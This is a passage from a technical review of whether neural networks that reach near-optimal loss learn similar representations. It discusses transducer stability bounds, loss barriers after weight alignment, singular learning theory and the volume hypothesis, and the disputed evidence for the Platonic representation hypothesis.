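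For linear transducers, the proof represents the interface as an infinite table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the probability of the combined sequence. The rank of the table, d, is the dimension of the smallest linear transducer. If d is finite, we can choose d histories and d continuations whose d-by-d table C is invertible. The d probabilities in a row's chosen columns then determine the rest of that row.

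Now suppose the interface changes slightly, so that no event has a probability that differs by more than ε. The d probabilities in each row are then wrong by at most ε, and reconstructing the full row multiplies the error by at most a constant Γ, which comes from the inverse of C. Comparing the two transducers before and after a step doubles the bound. If ε is small enough for the changed table to remain invertible, a linear map turns the new smallest transducer into the original one with an error of at most

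2Γε.

In the coin example, we can choose three histories (the empty history, the start symbol followed by 0, and the start symbol followed by 1) and three continuations (the empty one, 0 and 1). This gives Γ = 7, so the error is at most 14ε if ε is below about 0.13. Γ can be much larger for other interfaces. It grows when the chosen histories lead to almost the same predictions, so that small errors can make them hard to tell apart.

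The guarantee covers only the smallest linear transducers. A larger transducer can first be reduced to the smallest one for its interface, but the reduction can amplify the error, and no single limit on this amplification holds for all larger transducers.

Predictive transducers are more fragile. For example, suppose a process behaves like a fair coin tossed forever, unless its first 20 tosses are all tails, in which case every later toss is tails too. The probability of any event under this process differs from its probability under the fair coin by less than one in a million. But the fair coin's smallest predictive transducer has a single state, while the other process's has a state in which tails is certain. Mapping this state to the fair coin's only state creates an error of 1/2. Replacing 20 with a larger number makes the two processes closer without reducing this error.

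The linear result avoids the problem because it gives less weight to errors in rare states. The length of a linear transducer's state vector reflects the probability of the history so far, so a state that occurs once in a million runs has a tiny vector, and even a large relative error in it is small in absolute terms. In a predictive transducer, an error in a rare state counts as much as the same error in a common one.

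Cifuentes restores the predictive result by using a stricter distance between interfaces, defined as the largest difference between the two processes' predictions after any possible history, however rare. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the futures predicted by any two states of the original smallest transducer. If the new distance is at most ε, and ε is less than both 1 and Δ/2, every predictive transducer for the changed interface approximately reduces to that original transducer, with an error of at most ε.

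The proof uses the triangle inequality. If two histories lead to the same state in the changed process, their futures in the original process can differ by at most 2ε. Since this is less than Δ, they must also lead to the same state in the original process. In one of Cifuentes's examples, a system moves between three states and outputs the current one. Changing only the starting probabilities affects nothing after the first output. Since Δ is 1/6 in this example, the theorem applies to changes smaller than 1/12.

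This distance can be too strict because it covers futures of any length. For example, a single toss hardly distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, but after 100,000 tosses an observer could almost always identify the coin, and over unlimited tosses the distance between the two processes reaches 1. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, although both processes have one-state transducers whose probabilities differ by only one percentage point at each step. The same problem would arise over long texts for two language models with slightly different predictions for each token.

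It's also uncertain how far this applies to neural networks. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states in the residual streams of transformers, but knows of none that found a linear transducer. One could train networks on data from a known linear transducer and look for it in their representations.

### What the positive results have in common

All these guarantees exclude redundant structure. The curvature argument assumes a single minimum, the softmax theorem requires outputs that depend on every direction of the representation, and the results on transducers either exclude hidden information that doesn't affect predictions or compare only the smallest machines. The approximate contravariance theorems either count only units that the task requires or assume minimal layers. Without such restrictions, two models can have different representations even when their outputs are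 identical, so no bound on the difference between their outputs could guarantee similar representations.

Most of the guarantees also depend on how clearly the optimum separates the alternatives, which the constants μ, Γ and Δ all measure. When alternatives are nearly tied, the guarantees are weak or useless. We would need to estimate these constants for real networks to know whether an excess loss of 0.16 nats per token is small enough.

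Most importantly, anything that affects the measured similarity of two representations must also affect the measured closeness of the two models. A representation can depend heavily on unlikely answers and rare histories, but average loss gives them little weight. The log-likelihood variance distance and Cifuentes's stricter distance both give them more weight. The linear result instead gives rare histories little weight in the representation as well.

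Low loss alone therefore doesn't establish the fourth claim. If networks with nearly the lowest loss do have similar representations, the explanation must also depend on which of the many near-optimal solutions training tends to reach.

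## How are near-optimal solutions arranged among all possible weights?

The location of near-optimal solutions partly determines which ones training reaches. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss at that point can be pictured as its height. The near-optimal solutions could form a single valley, many separate basins or scattered points, and some could occupy far more of the space than others.

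### Copies of one network

Much of weight space consists of different points that compute the same function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer produces such points, and a layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, about 10^1166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent settings for a network with three such layers and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Rescaling ReLU units turns each of these points into a continuous family of equivalent points.

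Copies can look like separate solutions. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

computes the absolute value of x with two units, whose incoming weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second point, with incoming weights −1 and 1. Halfway along the straight line between these points, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. If x has a mean square of 1, the squared error climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This rise is the loss barrier, defined as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends.

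With only two units, every path between the copies crosses a barrier, because each incoming weight must pass through zero and the other unit can't compensate when it does. Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero makes a path without a barrier possible. We can set the third unit's incoming weight to −1 and gradually transfer the second unit's outgoing weight to it. The second unit then no longer affects the output, so we can move its incoming weight from −1 to 1 and transfer the first unit's outgoing weight to it. We can then move the first unit's incoming weight to −1 and transfer the third unit's outgoing weight to it. The two original units have now swapped places, and the output stayed correct throughout.

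### Paths between separately trained networks

Garipov et al. (2018) and Draxler et al. (2018) found bent paths of nearly constant loss between networks trained from different random starts. Frankle et al. (2020) found straight low-loss paths, but between networks that shared their starting weights and the early part of their training. Entezari et al. (2021) conjectured that, for most solutions SGD finds, reordering the units of one network would remove the loss barrier on the straight line to another.

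Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with an algorithm called weight matching, which searches for the reordering of network B's hidden units that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. For a single hidden layer, this is an assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs, and can be solved exactly and quickly. With several hidden layers, the problem is NP-hard because reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours. The algorithm therefore solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It uses no data and takes seconds to a few minutes.

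After matching, the barrier fell to zero for simple networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell by 67%. A barrier remained for networks of ordinary width and for networks early in training. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), the original results needed a particular normalisation layer and networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, although Jordan and colleagues soon removed the need for that layer by recalibrating the mixed network's activations.

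If a barrier remains after the units are reordered, that is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a better order. Finding no barrier between two networks is also weaker evidence for a single shared basin than it seems. *C²M³* (2024) used the same algorithm to match network A to B, B to C and C back to A. A's units did not return to their original order, and the reordered A was in a different basin from the original.

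The conjecture also fails for some low-loss solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight low-loss path. They conclude that such paths result from the bias of training, not from the architecture.

### Aligning transformers

Reordering is too restrictive for transformers, whose residual stream has no privileged axes and can therefore rotate freely. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allow such rotations. They start from weight matching, then use gradient descent to adjust the transformation so that mixtures of the two networks have lower loss, without changing what either network computes. For small vision transformers, this removed the barrier completely, while the same procedure restricted to reordering left a barrier of 0.45. Gradient descent hardly changed the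 order of attention heads and MLP units, and most of the gain came from small corrections to the rotation.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to much larger models and let both networks move towards each other. The table gives the loss barriers from the two studies.

| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
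|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

In principle, transforming both networks is no more flexible than transforming one, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one network. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia models from 0.27 to 0.18. Part of the earlier barrier was therefore there because the search had missed a better transformation, so all the barriers in the table are best read as upper limits.

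The Pythia results don't show that the two models lie in one near-optimal valley. The barrier between them is 0.18 nats per token, about as large as the whole gap of 0.16 nats estimated between Chinchilla and the true distribution of text, though the two figures come from different texts and tokenisers. The mixtures also did worse on a set of science questions, on which the original 1-billion-parameter model scored 83.9%, the aligned mixture 64.4% and the unaligned mixture 35.5%.

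Li and Shen's result also calls for caution because they fitted the alignment to text from WikiText and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. For the largest Pythia pair, the two original models have a perplexity of about 13, but a mixture with 90% of one and 10% of the other has a perplexity of 9.7. Without alignment, the corresponding mixtures are worse than the originals. The most likely explanation is that fitting the alignment also adapted the mixtures to WikiText, which would make the barrier lower there than on other text. Another limitation is that the two Pythia models in each pair were trained on nearly the same data, one of them on a version with duplicates removed.

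### Why flatter optima take up more room

Some near-optimal regions are far larger than others, whether or not they are connected. Suppose a network has one weight and two minima in different places. At a distance d from the minimum, the loss is d² for the first and d⁴ for the second. If we accept a loss of up to 10⁻⁴, the region around the first minimum is 0.02 wide and the region around the second is 0.2 wide. A weight drawn uniformly at random from the near-optimal set would therefore come from the flatter minimum's region with odds of 10 to 1. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the widths to 0.0002 and 0.02, which raises the odds to 100 to 1.

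In general the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so the exponents matter more than the constants as ε shrinks. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, extends this to any number of weights. Near a minimum, the volume of the region with a loss within ε of it is approximately

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ for each minimum separately and estimate it for trained networks. A lower λ means more volume at small ε.

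If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers λ by one half. The two-weight network whose optima satisfy w₂w₁ = 1 has λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because moving along the curve of solutions doesn't change the loss. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4. Volume depends on how we write down the weights, but λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

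For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the posterior probability of a region with loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ).

The learner may therefore prefer a worse solution with a lower λ until it has seen enough data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyzes this tradeoff in a small network that must represent six features with two units. One solution, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, places five features at the corners of a pentagon and drops the sixth. Another, with a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5, places all six at the corners of a hexagon. Keeping the sixth feature fixes two weights and a bias, which raises λ by 3/2.

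If we ignore smaller terms, the formula favours the pentagon by about 130 to 1 after 100 examples and the hexagon by about 27,000 to 1 after 1,000. The switch happens at around 445 examples. Two learners that follow the same rule but have different amounts of data would thus have different representations, one of which lacks a feature entirely.

### Volume or the optimiser?

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, so a region's size alone doesn't make training likely to end there. According to *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low λ. Under the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, solutions that perform well on new data fill most of the low-loss region, so almost any method of fitting the training data would find them. The alternative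 is that gradient descent favours solutions that are unusual among those that fit the training data.

The literal test of the hypothesis is "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This quickly becomes impossible. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of a trained 31-million-parameter language model at one in 10^360,000,000. However, the hypothesis depends only on relative volumes, and Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that performed well on new data. They doubt that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, but consider it plausible that training picks among basins roughly in proportion to their volume. This doesn't require any single basin to be large,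 because many small minima with similar performance can together occupy more volume than one large minimum, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out.

The early experiments gave conflicting results. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check on very small training sets and found that wider networks performed better only when trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets, estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation, and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones.

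Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied image classifiers whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible networks and steers away from accuracies it has already visited often, so it can estimate the share of networks at each accuracy even when that share is tiny. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the algorithm gave the following test accuracies for networks that fit the training data perfectly.

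| Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

Pakman and colleagues interpret the shrinking difference as a sign that volume matters more as data accumulate. However, the random network makes about 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. There is clearer evidence that random solutions become more alike, since the range of accuracies among them narrowed with every increase in training data.

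Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network with D layers of W units, and draw its weights uniformly from all settings within a fixed range that fit the data. Suppose a much smaller network, with layers of w units, could fit the same data. The large network contains the small one if w units in each layer reproduce it and are unaffected by the other units. Each of these w units needs its W incoming weights to be roughly right, which constrains about wWD weights in total. If each weight has a probability of 1/q of being close enough, a random network implements the small one with a probability of about q^(−wWD).

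A bad network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with a probability of at most e^(−tn). Good networks therefore outweigh bad ones once tn exceeds wWD log q, so the typical error is at most about

wWD log q / n.

With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the constraints involve about 100,000 of the 10 million weights. The remaining weights can take any value, and this freedom gives the good solutions their volume.

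*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can also fail. The task is to reconstruct a simple matrix from some of its measurements, using a product of weight matrices. As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of a random product behave more like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. Guess and check then does no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent still succeeds. With more depth, however, guess and check eventually becomes perfect, because a product of many random matrices is close to the simplest kind of matrix.

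The two theorems are compatible because Madhow and Wang's bound grows with W, so it guarantees nothing if the width increases while the amount of data stays fixed, the case Alexander and colleagues study. Measurements on trained networks also suggest that both influences operate. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to solutions with better test accuracy and a lower λ, which means the optimiser ended up in a larger region.

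### Rare clusters in the binary perceptron

Mathematicians have proved that algorithms find highly unusual solutions in one simple model, the symmetric binary perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the symmetric binary perceptron, each of the N weights is 1 or −1, and the sum for every random training pattern must lie between −κ√N and κ√N for some constant κ.

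With N = 10,000 and κ = 1, every sum must lie between −100 and 100. A random setting of the weights satisfies about 69% of patterns, so with 5,000 patterns we should expect roughly 10^2200 solutions. Yet almost all of them are isolated. Flipping one weight of a typical solution moves every sum by 2. About 70 of the sums are exactly at one of the limits, and each has an even chance of moving past it. The probability that they all stay within the limits is about one in 10^21, so it is unlikely that any of the 10,000 possible flips produces another solution. The isolation theorem also rules out small groups of flips.

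A learning method that moves in small steps should therefore get stuck, but simple algorithms succeed when there are few patterns per weight. Numerical work by Baldassi and colleagues suggested that these algorithms find dense clusters containing a tiny share of all solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such a cluster exists when there are few patterns per weight, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) reports that fast algorithms for the symmetric version also find solutions in the clustered part, even though its share of all solutions tends to zero as N grows.

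As density increases, the algorithms stop working before solutions stop existing. In the usual one-sided version, which requires each sum to exceed zero, solutions typically exist up to about 0.83 patterns per weight, but no known efficient method works close to this limit.

These results count against the simplest form of the volume hypothesis, since a randomly drawn solution would almost always be isolated. They are more consistent with training favoring solutions that have many others nearby. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) measures the density of nearby solutions in deep networks and reports that it predicts performance on new data well. However, a perceptron with two possible values per weight differs greatly from a deep network, where spare units and continuous weights can connect solutions that would otherwise be isolated.

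### Rashomon sets

Statisticians call the set of all near-optimal models in a given class the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The definition does not refer to weights. If the class consists of functions, all 10^1166 reorderings of a layer's units count as one member, so the size of the set reflects how many different functions are near-optimal.

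*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how many near-optimal models there are, how much their predictions differ and how much they differ in the input features they use. A set of models can be high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, if two features agree in 99% of cases, a model that uses only the first will make nearly the same predictions as one that uses only the second.

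For some simple classes, such as small decision trees, researchers can list every near-optimal model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes how they instead search for such models among neural networks, for instance by changing the random seed, switching off random units or deliberately perturbing the weights. Changing the seed finds only models that the training method tends to reach. These can be a vanishingly small and atypical part of the whole set, as in the binary perceptron, so agreement among trained networks is weak evidence about the near-optimal models that training never reaches.

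### From nearness in weights to representations

Networks with nearly identical weights have nearly identical representations. If two first layers differ by a matrix ΔW, the sums they compute for an input x differ by at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, and later layers amplify the difference by a limited factor. The converse is false, because reordering a network's units produces a copy that is far away in weight space but has the same representation except for the order of the units.

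Two solutions joined by a low-loss path can still have very different weights. In the planes example with a single task, one optimal network can carry x₂ in its spare unit and another x₃. If neither network gives that unit an outgoing weight, every mixture of the two gives perfect answers, so the straight line between them has no barrier, even though their second units have nothing in common. Solutions in the same cluster can also be far apart. The most distant members of the cluster that Abbe and colleagues found disagree on nearly all their weights.

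Greater volume can even make a shared representation less likely. In Madhow and Wang's construction, 990 of the 1,000 units in each layer can respond to anything, because their outputs don't affect the working units. Two randomly drawn solutions could implement the same small network and still have almost unrelated hidden layers by any measure that counts all units equally. Weight decay would again remove this freedom.

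Still, the absence of a loss barrier between two deep networks is some evidence that they share features. Averaging the networks' weights roughly averages the activations of their paired units. If two paired units each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance (1 + ρ)/2. If the pairs are uncorrelated, the signal loses half its variance at every layer, leaving about a thousandth after ten layers. Normalisation layers can restore the scale but not the lost information. The averaged network can therefore work well only if the units that matter have reasonably similar partners.

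Li and Shen interpret their results as a sign that the convergence described by the Platonic representation hypothesis extends to the weights. A version of this claim is plausible for the wide ResNets and small vision transformers, where the loss barrier vanishes, at least for the features that affect the output. The evidence is weaker for the large language models. Models made by mixing the weights of two aligned models lose much of the originals' ability to answer questions, and we can't tell from a score computed only from the loss which parts of the two representations failed to match.

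## Do independently trained networks end up with similar representations?

The loss barrier between two separately trained networks is only an indirect measure of how similar their representations are, because it also depends on how sensitive the networks are to changes in their weights. A more direct test is to compare their activations on the same inputs.

### Early comparisons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and tried to align units across them in three ways. They paired single units, predicted each unit from a few units in the other network, and matched groups of units. In the same year, Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching to join a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. Huh and colleagues report that the combined network still performed well, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

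Kornblith and colleagues later used CKA to compare copies of one architecture trained from different random starts, and found that each layer most resembled the corresponding layer in other copies. Bansal and colleagues used stitching to show that image networks trained without labels closely resemble those trained with labels. They used the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, for the possibility that all successful networks represent the world alike.

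### Vision models, language models and a score of 0.16

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by how well their representations transferred to a standard set of new visual tasks, then measured the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The overlap was higher in the groups that transferred better. Since architecture, objective and data all varied at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

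They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, had the highest overlap, but their overlap fell after further training on ImageNet classification.

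The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. Each input had ten neighbours, so a picture and its caption shared 1.6 on average. Two unrelated representations of the 1,024 pairs would share about 0.1 neighbours per input, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

### What unrelated networks would score

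Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers calculate the scores. One problem is width. Suppose two networks each have d units whose activations on n inputs are independent random numbers. Their expected CKA is then about

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these values, but wider models still score higher by chance. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs.

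Depth can also raise reported similarity by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A score s then becomes

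(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern.

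Gröger and colleagues also found no alignment after calibration with a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. So the models' representations became more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. They therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that representations converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still evidence of a trend, though weaker.

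### Neighbours, trees and distances

You and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they introduce a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input. In the earlier example with three photographs, the tree links the cat to the dog and the cat to the truck. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

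On the same 204 model pairs, neighbour overlap and tree overlap were both significantly above chance in every case after calibration. Both generally increased with model capability, and their rank correlation across pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then counted each shared link only to the extent that the models agreed about its length. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each link the weight

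exp(−|log(distance in model A / distance in model B)| / τ),

where τ is now the tolerance. A link whose two lengths differ by 10% has a weight of about 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, but almost zero at τ = 0.01.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline alone doesn't show that the geometry differs greatly. We would expect roughly these figures if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20%. Even that level of agreement may be weak evidence of similarity, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. The increase in scores with capability also flattened as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative than the decline itself.

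Shi and colleagues dispute the evidence for global convergence that comes from overlap between minimum spanning trees. Every such tree must link each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping a longer link for that one would shorten the tree. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures local agreement. The number of other shared links still exceeded chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

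They also question the calibration that weakened the CKA trend. The pair of layers with the highest score on matching inputs may not be the pair with the highest score on shuffled ones, so a single layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole model. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared models at a fixed layer, halfway through or at the end, the trend kept the same direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether global geometry converges.

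Another dispute concerns the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows too. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to a change of scale. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures are usually much more similar to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. With sentence encoders, the overlap stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the inputs.

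### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbourhoods might agree while distances don't. They suppose that each object has a small number of attributes, and that a network represents the object as

a weighted sum of attribute vectors + noise.

Each object has the same attributes in every network, but the attribute vectors and their weights depend on the network. If different attributes have nearly perpendicular vectors and the noise is small, the inner product between two objects' representations comes almost entirely from the attributes they share.

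Suppose a cat and a dog share the attributes "animal" and "pet", while a cat and a truck share none. One network may give more weight to "animal" and another to "pet". Both will place the cat closer to the dog than to the truck, but how much closer can differ. The theorem behind this argument requires the weights to stay within limits, because a network that gave almost no weight to either attribute could represent the cat as hardly more similar to the dog than to the truck.

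To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They compared 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original representations, especially when the two models handled different types of data. The few exceptions were weak and mostly involved models that handled the same type.

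They also found that representations of common words agree more than those of rare ones. The overlap drops by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Errors in statistical estimates from f examples scale the same way, which suggests that some disagreement comes from having too little data. The pattern remained when they compared only words of one grammatical type or words that each model treats as a single token.

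None of these researchers disputes that neighbour overlap between vision and language models exceeds chance, and none has shown that the models agree on exact distances. They disagree about why global measures lost their trend, whether tree overlap adds anything to neighbour overlap, and why CKA rises with width. Gröger and colleagues treat that rise as a chance effect. Bangachev and colleagues argue that wider models also have more room for nearly perpendicular attribute vectors, so their representations become more alike for a real reason. They found that these vectors overlap less in wider models, while the original representations do not. Both effects could occur together.

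The evidence in this dispute is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 picture-caption pairs as You and colleagues. Both groups also used language models from the same few families, which date from 2022 and 2023. The models that Bangachev and colleagues tested had at most 4 billion parameters. These measurements may not apply to today's largest models.

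### How early do networks become alike?

Calibration can show that two representations are related, but not why. If networks become alike because they approach the same optimum, their similarity should increase as the loss falls. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of ResNet and VGG image classifiers with different random seeds throughout training. They trained the networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-100 and 80 on ImageNet.

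Most of the similarity between two networks, measured after rotating one's representations to best match the other's, appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy levelled off. Comparing each early network with a fully trained one gave the same result. The earliest layers were already similar before training, because even random weights preserve much of the structure of an image. Similarity also showed little systematic increase after the first epoch in vision transformers and in a network trained without labels.

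Pairs of Pythia language models were most similar after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, or 3% of their training data. Their similarity then stayed level or fell slightly, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training matter more to this similarity than the final solution to the task.

This is good evidence against the idea that similarity keeps growing until networks reach the optimum. But it doesn't show that networks become alike before they learn anything useful. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million images, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when during that epoch the similarity appeared.

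Most of the improvement in loss also comes early. A language model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. For a model with 160 million parameters, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 3.0 after 9 billion tokens and 2.6 after 300 billion. These figures are rough because the law describes different models, but they suggest that the Pythia models had made about 95% of their total improvement by the time their similarity peaked. A common optimum could therefore explain why similarity rose early, but not why it didn't increase further.

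The measure may also have missed later changes, because the best rotation, like CKA, gives little weight to fine detail. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might reveal more gradual convergence.

They also tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. Early layers remained about as similar across networks as on ordinary photographs, but later layers became less similar. In the later layers, similarity was higher on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This suggests that the task does matter in those layers. However, the altered images also differ from the shared training data, so both explanations predict less agreement on them.

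### Do the individual units match?

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, asked whether networks converge on the same units. They trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, with the networks in some pairs 32 times wider than those in others. In each pair, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as well as possible. The loss barrier between the networks fell as they became wider, but the correlation between matched units hardly changed.

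Wide networks may simply be more tolerant of noise. Averaging a trained network's weights with a random network's also did less damage when the networks were wide, even though the random network had learned nothing, so a low loss barrier is weaker evidence of shared features than it first appears.

More surprisingly, training made the units of two networks match less well at every width except the narrowest. Although many sets of units can work well, most rotations of a working set do not. When Brown and colleagues rotated a layer, froze it and retrained the later layers, accuracy fell about as much as if they had replaced the trained layer with random weights.

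*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) is more positive, reporting that units match better than chance across random seeds, architectures and datasets. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result because they compared trained networks with untrained ones, whereas *Soft Matching Distance* compares trained networks with rotated versions of themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also used rotation as a baseline. For VGG19 trained on ImageNet, unit-matching scores ranged across layers from 0.29 to 0.80 before rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after it. Scores for vision transformers did not drop in this way.

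Individual units in language models match across models slightly better than randomly rotated axes do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of 12 models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model with its most correlated unit in another and tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original units scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could find scored much higher than the original units, so the units are far from a perfect match.

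*Contravariance Theory* doesn't predict even this small preference for particular axes in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser, which uses a separate step size for each weight, may be responsible. The preference developed slowly. In Pythia models of five sizes, the difference between original and rotated units rose from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, with the largest increase after the first fifth of training. Some agreement between models therefore appears much later than the overall similarity that Kapoor and colleagues measured. This later agreement could come from the task or from many steps with the same optimiser.

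### Shared architecture and shared data

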